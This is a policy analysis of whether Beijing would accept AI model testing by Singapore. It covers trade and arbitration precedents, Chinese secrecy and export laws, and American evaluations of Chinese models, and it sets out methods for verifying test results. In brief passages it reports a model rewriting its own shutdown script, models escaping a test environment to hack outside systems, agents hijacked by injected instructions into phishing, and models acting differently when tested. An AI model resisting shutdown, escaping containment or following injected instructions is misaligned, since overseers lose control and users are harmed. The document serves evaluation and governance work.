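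China relies on Singapore's checks in some other fields. In 2012 their customs services agreed to recognise each other's "authorised economic operators", companies that customs officers have vetted as reliable traders. If Singapore approves an exporter, Chinese customs officers can clear its goods faster and inspect them less often. The two countries upgraded their customs cooperation in 2025, Batam News Asia reported. In 2024 they signed protocols for exporting farmed fish from Singapore to China, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *20th Joint Council for Bilateral Cooperation and Related Joint Steering Council Meetings*. Under such protocols, the exporting country's authorities normally inspect the goods and certify them as safe.

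The record also includes a digital pilot, described by MDDI, in which the Singapore Academy of Law and a certification authority in Shanghai recognise digital versions of the certificates that each country's appointed bodies issue to authenticate public documents. A company registering a business in the other country could then avoid a slow paper process.

These arrangements reach the second degree, mutual recognition, although none of them involves AI. The customs arrangement doesn't show any special trust in Singapore, because China has similar ones with dozens of other economies, including the European Union. The arrangements are also fairly safe for China. For example, a customs officer who doubts Singapore's vetting can open the container. A commercial AI test would be similarly safe. If a testing firm in Singapore reported that a Chinese shopping assistant didn't reveal customers' addresses,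 the CAC could accept the report and run its own test if complaints came in.

The fish and freight cases are therefore reasonable precedents for accepting test reports on ordinary chatbots, but not for giving testers access to an unreleased model, where the main worry is a leak.

### Chinese companies and Singapore's arbitrators

Chinese companies regularly let arbitrators in Singapore decide who broke a contract, which takes much more judgement than certifying fish. This makes commercial arbitration the closest existing test of whether Chinese parties trust verdicts from Singapore.

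In arbitration, companies agree to have private arbitrators decide their dispute instead of a court. A Chinese battery maker and an Indian buyer might name the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) in their contract. In a dispute, they can usually help choose the arbitrators, whose decision, called an award, binds both companies. If the battery maker loses and refuses to pay, the buyer can take the award to a Chinese court. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that China joined in 1987, the court can refuse to enforce the award only on limited grounds, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with Chinese public policy. For companies, China therefore already accepts the equivalent of the fifth degree, a binding verdict, and its own courts enforce it.

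SIAC received 886 new cases in 2025, its second-highest total. Mainland China was the largest source of foreign parties, with 378, ahead of Vietnam with 337, India with 178 and the United States with 83, according to SIAC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A single case can have several parties, and SIAC attributes the Chinese and Vietnamese totals partly to a series of 135 related cases in which it only appointed the arbitrators. In 2024, when SIAC had 625 new cases, South Koreans were its top users, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore International Arbitration Centre statistics reveal steady caseload and wider international reach*. The 2025 figures show that Chinese companies use SIAC, but they exaggerate how many normally do.

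Chinese institutions seem happy to work with the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC). In November and December 2025, SIAC signed three memoranda with legal and commercial bodies in China, including the Chongqing Arbitration Commission, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore and China sign MOUs to promote international arbitration* (2025). China also has a much larger arbitration business of its own. CIETAC, its best-known international arbitration body, accepted 5,736 new cases in 2025.

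Arbitration is a poor sign of political trust, because Chinese companies use American arbitration as well. *International Commercial Arbitration in Asia* (2026) reports that 174 Chinese parties used the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, a division of the American Arbitration Association, in 2023. This does not show that Beijing is ready to let Americans judge its AI models. A company picks an arbitration centre that its foreign partner will agree to and whose awards courts will enforce, and Beijing has little reason to object.

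Chinese companies that go to SIAC don't have to put all their trust in Singaporeans, either. The arbitrators appointed in 2025 included 151 from Singapore, 17 from the United States and 12 from mainland China. A Chinese lawyer sits on SIAC's board and two more sit on its Court of Arbitration, whose president is American. An AI testing centre could copy this by letting Beijing and Washington each choose some of the engineers. The Chinese engineers could then object to a slanted test while it was happening. A mixed team would do less to prevent leaks, since each extra engineer could copy files.

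The Singapore Convention on Mediation is weaker evidence than its name suggests. China and the United States both signed this United Nations treaty on the day it opened for signature in August 2019, but neither had ratified it by mid-2025. It helps companies enforce settlements reached through mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties agree but can't impose a decision. The treaty is named after Singapore because the signing ceremony took place there, and the mediation itself need not. The signatures show that both countries were comfortable with Singapore as the host of a treaty on commercial law, which requires much less trust than accepting it as a judge.

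### The South China Sea award

China reacted very differently when foreign arbitrators ruled on its maritime claims. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against it under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry declared the ruling "null and void" and said that China "neither accepts nor recognizes it".

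Beijing's objections would be easy to adapt to an AI test. The first was that the tribunal had no right to hear the case. The convention lets countries opt out of compulsory rulings on certain subjects, and in 2006 China opted out for several subjects, including maritime boundaries and military activities. China argued that the Philippines' case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, but the tribunal disagreed.

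The second objection was about who chose the arbitrators. Because China refused to take part, Shunji Yanai, the Japanese president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, appointed four of the five. A Chinese vice foreign minister, Liu Zhenmin, publicly questioned Yanai's impartiality. If testers in Singapore reported that a Chinese model could help someone build a weapon, Beijing could say that the testers had exceeded their mandate and that friends of the United States had picked them. So even if Singapore's American ties didn't stop China from agreeing to a test, those ties would give Beijing an excuse to reject the result.

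Singapore had no part in the ruling and claims none of the disputed waters, but its relations with China still suffered. After the award, Singapore urged all parties to respect legal and diplomatic processes. In September 2016 the Global Times accused it of trying to insert a reference to the award into a document of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Singapore's ambassador in Beijing, Stanley Loh, denied this in a public letter. Observers at the time linked the seizure of Singapore's armoured vehicles in Hong Kong two months later to this quarrel as well as to Taiwan. Lee Hsien Loong was absent when leaders of 29 other countries went to Beijing for Xi's Belt and Road summit in May 2017, though he visited that September and relations recovered. Singapore faced all this for supporting a legal process that others had run, so a government that issued an unwelcome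 verdict itself could expect worse.

The Philippines' case differs from Singapore's tests, though, because China never accepted the tribunal's authority, whereas it would have agreed to the tests beforehand. China has also obeyed foreign rulings that it disliked. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, in a case that the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought. China dropped its export quotas the next year. Rare earths are strategically important, so Beijing doesn't automatically reject an outside ruling that benefits a rival. But the WTO ruling only required China to change a trade policy, not to give up territory or reveal a secret.

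In May 2025, China hosted the signing of a convention that created the International Organization for Mediation, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong and handles disputes between states as well as investment and commercial disputes. China could have supported an existing centre in a third country, but it chose a city under its own sovereignty and a method in which no outsider can impose a result. A Singaporean test with a binding verdict would be run by a body outside China's sovereignty, and that body could impose a result.

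### Whether an AI model is a product or a security matter

China has long drawn a legal line between commerce and affairs of state. When it joined the New York Convention, it limited its obligations to commercial disputes, as the United States had done, and its Supreme People's Court excluded disputes between foreign investors and governments from that category. Its record with Singapore follows the same line. Beijing recognises Singapore's vetting of traders and enforces arbitration awards from Singapore against Chinese companies, but it has never let Singapore rule on anything it regards as a matter of national security, or given it anything as sensitive as model weights.

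Whether China would accept a Singaporean AI test would therefore depend a lot on whether it saw the model as a commercial product or a military asset. A Chinese company could probably have a customer-service chatbot tested in Singapore without much objection from Beijing. It could probably also let testers query a more capable model that is already on sale, since foreign customers can query it anyway. An unreleased model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks looks much more like a military asset.

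An ordinary commercial test can also reveal a capability that matters to national security. Suppose a Singaporean firm is checking a Chinese model for a hospital and finds that it gives real help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The firm's report to the hospital would then contain information that American intelligence agencies would want. Beijing could anticipate this and agree only to tests of fairness, privacy and reliability, not hacking or weapons. That would suit companies selling chatbots, but it would leave out the dangers that Washington would most want a third country to check.

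## The case that China would refuse any foreign tester

If Beijing treats its best models as security assets, it might turn away a tester from Switzerland or Brazil as readily as one from Singapore. On this view, the American warships in Singapore's ports make little difference, and moving the testing centre to a more neutral country would not help. China has its own tests and testers, and its laws stop companies from showing sensitive technology to foreigners without permission.

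### How China tests its own models

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to register it with the CAC. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 2 exempts systems that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory's unreleased models need no registration.

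To register, a company first carries out a security assessment or hires an outside assessor to do it. The company then applies to the CAC's office in its province, submitting the assessment report, the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which decides. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

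The tests come from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published them as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, and the company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. Assessors draw 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds questions that should be refused, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in the sample. A third bank, meant to catch excessive caution, holds harmless questions, some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

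For example, a chatbot should refuse to help a user organise a movement for Tibetan independence. If a user asks what the National People's Congress does, it should answer, and in terms the authorities find acceptable.

Eight of the 31 risks fall under "core socialist values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism, but also terrorism and obscenity. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as breach of copyright, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers. So about a quarter of the list is at least partly political. Politics is more prominent in the questions that a model must refuse, because those come only from the core-values and discrimination groups. No item on the list measures how much a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network.

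Chinese officials know about those dangers. An initial draft of the TC260 document mentioned long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or helps make biological weapons, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese counterparts to the American and British AI safety institutes. The first draft of the national standard did not mention these risks. TC260 instead discussed biological weapons and loss of human control in a separate, voluntary framework.

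The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which completed the mapping with Singapore in November 2026, is one of China's main testers and has evaluated AI products as an outside party since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes CAICT's platform, Fangsheng, as checking chatbots' answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Fangsheng also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which suggests some worry about AI escaping human control. Companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell, much as an AI Verify report does in Singapore.

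CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Other members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it can't approve or ban a model, and much of its work is representing Chinese safety research abroad. Testers in Singapore who wanted to talk to Chinese colleagues would probably start there, but they wouldn't get any promise about what the CAC would do.

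Tests for dangerous capabilities come mostly from laboratories and research groups. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the risk policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, under which a model needs separate approvals for online service and for the release of its weights. The article also covers a recent outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. One of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without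 the provider's safeguards, and in 12% with them.

Concordia's unflattering result became public, so domestic testing in China is more than a formality. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If they trust Chinese institutions to keep AI under control, they have less need for a foreign tester.

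Still, China's own testing system is a reason to refuse only those foreign tests that would replace it. The CAC could hardly accept a Singapore report in place of its own assessment, because Singaporean assessors would then have to judge whether an answer about Taiwan satisfied the Communist Party. But the published registration tests do not cover pathogens or hacking, so a Singapore test of those would not replace the CAC's work, and Beijing would need another reason to refuse it.

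### Legal limits on showing a model to foreigners

Chinese law supplies several possible reasons. The table sets out the main provisions and the degree of acceptance that each would block.

| Law | What it restricts | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 17 | Public services need a security assessment and registration in China. | The CAC's recognition of Singapore's test results. Private buyers could still rely on them. |
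| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. | Weight access for a foreign regulator, and possibly query access. |
| State Secrets Law, Articles 13 and 28 | Scientific and technological matters can be state secrets, which nobody may take or send abroad without approval. | Weight access to any model that Beijing classifies, and in practice query access too. |
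| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Espionage includes illegally supplying foreigners with data that bear on national security and interests. | Query or weight access to a sensitive model without Beijing's consent. |
| Export Control Law, Articles 2 and 12 | Exporters need a licence for controlled technology, and for unlisted items that they know could endanger national security. | Weight access. |

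None of these laws prevents China from mapping its frameworks to Singapore's or signing a treaty that binds it to a tester's verdict.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the provision most obviously aimed at foreign governments, but it covers only requests from judicial and law enforcement bodies. IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify, might count as a law enforcement body because it enforces Singapore's telecoms and media rules. A private testing firm such as Resaro or Vulcan would not, although a Chinese lawyer might worry if the firm planned to pass its findings to IMDA. Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include model weights. It is less clear whether the definition also includes answers that a model generates on request. In serious cases, a company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of up to five million yuan, about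 $700,000, and may lose its business licence.

Bringing the testers to China would solve only part of the problem. Article 2 of the Export Control Law also treats a Chinese company's provision of a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation as an export, so the company could need a licence to give controlled weights to a Singaporean engineer in Hangzhou, just as it would to send them to Singapore. The government can also extend its controls quickly. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added content-recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in the deal. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, under Chinese export and investment rules.

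The secrecy and espionage laws would probably deter companies more than the export rules would, because nobody outside the government can be sure what those laws prohibit. A laboratory might think that its model's hacking ability was a commercial matter and later learn that the security ministry disagreed. Its lawyers would want written permission before anyone from Singapore tested the model.

But nearly all these restrictions allow exceptions with the Chinese authorities' approval, so Beijing can permit testing even though a laboratory can't agree to it alone. Despite the restrictions, Chinese laboratories also regularly publish model weights, which goes much further than showing them to one tester. Beijing has so far judged that the commercial and diplomatic gains from open models outweigh the loss of control, but that could change. Analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight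 models* (Shen, 2026) warned in July that new rules might be close as Chinese models caught up with American ones. If Beijing stopped laboratories from publishing their best weights, foreign testers would need its permission far more often.

### American tests of Chinese models

For now, foreign governments test Chinese models without asking Beijing. The most active is the United States, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, CAISI can run the model on hardware it rents. CAISI's first large evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It has since evaluated models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber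 Capabilities*.

| Published | Chinese models | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with partners | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%. |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. |
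| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | Its abilities were about eight months behind the leading American models. |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Tests of general ability, hacking and safeguards | It matched a leading American model from February at hacking, and its safeguards allowed help with writing exploits. |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 41 exploit-writing tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | It scored 32% on the exploit tasks. In the network attack it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. |

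The 2025 evaluation also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents, for instance with malicious instructions the agents came across while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

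To measure how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind, CAISI used a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. A model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI scaled the scores so that 400 more points meant ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any given task. On a task where DeepSeek's model would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

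DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The gap came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, such as PortBench, a private CAISI programming test on which V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has a good reason for keeping the test private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the questions, but this also means that DeepSeek can't rerun it and a Chinese official has to take CAISI's word for the result. A tester in Singapore would face the same difficulty.

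The Kimi K3 test came closest to what a third country would do. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model, when its weights were not yet public. They ran only a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. They had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full capabilities. A third country would need the developer's help to do the same with a closed Chinese model. UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for hacking ability, so the US is not alone in testing Chinese models.

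### How Beijing has reacted

China's foreign ministry protested in October 2026 after Washington ordered US government agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). A month earlier, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. Mao called for an end to "unfounded accusations", as Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

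These protests were about a ban and an accusation, not CAISI's test results, so they are only indirect evidence of how Beijing regards outside testing. They suggest that it sees American findings about Chinese AI as a first step towards trade restrictions, and Washington has given it reason to think so. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

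American officials could use a report from Singapore the same way. If Singapore found that a Chinese model was easy to hijack, they could cite the finding to support the next ban, and it would carry more weight than one from CAISI because Singapore is not China's rival. Beijing would have this worry about any credible foreign tester, however friendly. The worry is a better reason to refuse them all than the existence of a Chinese testing system, and it applies even when the tester is honest and keeps every secret.

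The distillation dispute also shows why query access is a risk, since anyone who can put enough questions to a strong model can use the answers to train another. A testing team would send far fewer questions than a company trying to copy the model, but a Chinese laboratory would still want to limit the number and have some control over who kept the answers.

Political content would cause a different problem. The CAC tests whether a chatbot keeps to the official line, while CAISI marks a chatbot down for repeating it. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The same answer about Taiwan could therefore help a model register in Beijing and count against it in Washington. Singapore couldn't satisfy both agencies and would do better to leave political content out of its tests.

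### The international network and China's own organisation

China was not a founding member of the main international group for government AI testers and is not known to have joined since. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including the United States, Britain and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is also not known to have taken part in the group's joint tests, some of which Singapore has led.

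China's absence from the network is weak evidence that it would refuse an invitation, because the US government hosted the founding meeting and the members were mostly American allies. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) traces the network to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which the European Union and ten countries signed. Singapore was among them, but China was not. Yet China had attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and signed its declaration alongside the United States. China seems more comfortable with large meetings where it helps write the text than with a small group of technical bodies that others have set up.

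Beijing has since founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and it aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's article mentions no role for it in testing models.

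Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told parliament on 9 September that the government would consider its invitation to WAICO alongside its wider engagement with China and other international AI initiatives (MDDI, 2026). She said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. Singapore therefore has no regional decision it can cite to justify its choice, and two of its neighbours have already joined WAICO. Teo also discouraged "one-to-one comparisons" between initiatives, presumably because members of parliament had asked her to compare the Chinese organisation with the American one.

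The invitation shows that Beijing wants Singapore in WAICO, but not that it wants Singapore to evaluate Chinese models. Singapore would be one of dozens of members in a body based in China. If WAICO ever took up testing, Beijing might find it much easier to let Singaporean engineers test models in Shanghai than to have Chinese models tested in Singapore, but Washington would be unlikely to trust the results.

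### Signs that Beijing would accept outsiders

China's official plans do leave room for international testing. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system of risk testing and evaluation and for countries to share information about AI threats, though it named no foreign tester. The study by Chin and colleagues, funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and with a China section written by CAICT staff, recommends a global benchmark for AI safety and security. Leading Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined other Chinese and Western researchers in calling for ways to verify countries' claims about AI safety. Xi and Trump agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that would work, according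 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The best evidence comes from weapons control. Since ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, China has let international inspectors into its declared chemical sites hundreds of times. It also accepts nuclear inspections at civilian plants it has chosen to list. So Beijing will let foreigners check even sensitive sites, but under the chemical treaty the United States accepts inspection too, and China has a seat on the body that oversees the inspectors. Singapore's testers would have a better chance if American models went through the same tests and Chinese officials helped write the rules.

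## The case that checkable methods could replace trust in Singapore

Even if Chinese officials had helped write the rules, they would want to know whether the testers had followed them. On this view, the test would leave records that a rival could check, so China would not have to take Singapore's word for it, and Singapore's American ties would matter much less. A government needs to trust that a tester is competent, honest and able to keep secrets, and each method of checking replaces only some of that trust.

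### Ways to check a test

The simplest step is to publish the software that runs the test. Singapore already does this with Moonshot, and Britain's AI Security Institute does it with a similar tool, Inspect. The software sends questions to the model, collects the answers and scores them. A Chinese engineer could read the code and find errors, such as a rule that marks a correct answer wrong because of a stray full stop. China would then need much less trust in the tester's competence. But publishing the code doesn't prove that the tester ran that code or reported the actual results, and it does nothing to protect secrets.

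Good records help show whether a tester was honest, because a second team can use them to retrace the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government testers to which Singapore belongs, tells evaluators to keep every question and answer, along with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code.

The two governments could also agree on the test questions before anyone runs the model. Singapore then couldn't give Chinese models a harder test than American ones. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model. If the testers say in advance that they will call a score above 40% dangerous, they can't later decide that 35% is dangerous too.

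If the governments agree on the test items, they don't have to trust the tester's choice of test, but sharing the items creates a secrecy problem. A developer that sees them can train its model to pass, and a good set of questions about pathogens is dangerous in itself. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The governments could instead agree on the topics, difficulty and number of items, and let the testers draw the items from a sealed pool.

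Beijing would then want proof that nobody had swapped the sealed items after seeing early results. A cryptographic commitment can provide it. The tester adds a long random number to the file of items and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The tester publishes the string, which reveals nothing useful about the items. After the test, auditors receive the file and recompute the string. If even one character of the file has changed, the strings won't match, and no known computer could find a different file that produces the same string.

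A developer can commit to a model version in the same way, by publishing the hash of its weights. Commitments remove the need to trust the tester or the developer about what each fixed in advance, but they can't show that the test items were fair. With query access, they also can't show that the committed model is the one answering. A laboratory could publish the hash of one model and send the testers' questions to a weaker one, so someone has to check at the machine. Differences in performance can also have innocent causes. NAAIMES warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, for example because one has compressed the weights.

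A leak is harder to guard against. Testing inside the developer's country does the most to prevent one. Singapore's engineers could travel to Hangzhou, work on a computer with no internet connection and leave with only an agreed summary. If an American agency had infiltrated their laboratory in Singapore, it would not find the model's weights to copy. The engineers would still remember what they had seen, and Chinese law would still require official permission.

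This arrangement also makes the testers depend on their hosts, who could record the sealed items or present a doctored model. The testers would also need the skill to contain a capable model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta and Anthropic later disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations' systems (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

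A joint team that included Chinese engineers would replace much of the trust in Singapore's honesty, though it would add people who could leak information. However, engineers can take part in a test without being able to check its results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's role in a joint test that Singapore led. Kenyan reviewers graded the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis. Singapore ran the models and built the tools, and the paper found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the evaluation. A Chinese team on the same terms would be putting its name to results it couldn't verify.

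The most thorough check is for a second laboratory to repeat the test. This removes most of the need to trust Singapore's competence and honesty, but it exposes the model to a second group of people. For Chinese models, Beijing could limit that risk by using CAICT, the state institute that already evaluates them, though CAICT would have to become more open. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated two of them high risk, but most of the results it reports are anonymous.

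CAICT could show that Singapore had not marked a Chinese model down unfairly, but not that it had been equally strict with a secret American model, which CAICT could not access. For that, Chinese observers would have to visit the American laboratory, choose some of the test items themselves and watch the testers rerun them. Beijing can therefore check verdicts on its own models much more easily than verdicts on American ones, and a deal on AI limits would depend on both.

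### How much checking is enough

A checker can often detect falsified results by re-running a small random sample of a test instead of all of it. Suppose Singapore reports 10,000 results and has falsified 5% of them. If the checker re-runs 60 items chosen at random, the chance that all 60 reported results are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The checker therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

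If Singapore has falsified only 1% of the results, the checker needs to re-run 299 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of catching it. Falsifying 1% can change the overall score by at most one percentage point, but it could hide the one answer that gave working instructions for making a nerve agent. The checker would therefore do better to check every result in the most dangerous categories.

The calculation assumes that the full set of results is much larger than the sample, and that Singapore hands over its results before it learns which items the checker will pick. To make the choice random, Beijing and Singapore could each commit to a secret number, then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the items, so that neither could control the selection.

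It also assumes that a false result always shows up on a re-run and that an honest one never looks false. But NAAIMES notes that answers can vary even when evaluators turn off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. If 2% of honest results came out differently the second time, a sample of 60 would contain at least one mismatch about 70% of the time without any cheating. A single mismatch would therefore justify reading the logs but not accusing anyone. Re-running also catches only altered results, so it would not expose a tester who had made little effort to draw out what a model could do.

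Two honest laboratories can also get different scores by chance. Suppose each draws 400 items at random from the same large pool, and the model would pass 80% of the whole pool. The standard error of each score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 times as large, about 2.8 points. In 95% of cases, the difference will be within 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points. Singapore could therefore report 82% and the second laboratory 77% without either having made a mistake.

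This assumes that the laboratories test the same version of the model with the same settings and grading, and that the items are independent. If many items are variations on one trick, the scores could differ by more. To reduce the margin to one point, each laboratory would need about 12,300 items. Using the same items in both laboratories would require less testing, because the scores would then differ only through variation in the model's answers. Either way, the governments should agree in advance how to treat a model that scores just above the pass mark in one laboratory and just below it in the other.

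Neither calculation helps if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that clues in a question can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may detect them without mentioning them in its output. Two laboratories using the same items could then get the same misleading result, and their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm it.

### How far laboratories have disagreed

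The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises that show how well these methods work among friendly governments. Singapore helped lead all three. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports on the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cover the later two.

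| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Design | How far results differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States | All three gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B school maths problems and reading comprehension. | Maths scores ran from 89.9% to 96.4% before corrections, and reading scores from 73.3 to 82.7. |
| Languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Two open-weight models answered harmful or risky requests in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. | An AI judge and human reviewers disagreed on up to 18.9% of answers in a language. |
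| Agents | Singapore on fraud and data leaks; the UK, the EU and Australia on hacking | Agents attempted 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks. | On fraud and leaks, AI judges and human reviewers disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. |

The maths test in the pilot is the best evidence that checking works. Singapore first reported 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The gap was far too large to be chance on a test with more than 1,300 problems, and Singapore and the United States had even shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Someone who saw only the first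 scores might have suspected Singapore of marking the model down.

The gap in the reading test came from different instructions, not a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British team used basic ones. The American score was more than nine points higher. When an ability is dangerous, the choice between testing what a model can do with good instructions and what it does with basic ones could decide the verdict, so rival governments would have to agree beforehand how hard the testers should try.

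Grading caused more trouble in the language exercise. The AI judge often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. The French reviewer thought instructions for disabling copyright protection were usable, while the English reviewer thought similar instructions weren't. Korea's four reviewers sometimes differed widely, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Still, when verdicts on the same request differed between English and another language, more than 80% of the mismatches came from real differences in the model's answers. A second laboratory can reproduce the answers, but people still have to judge how harmful they are.

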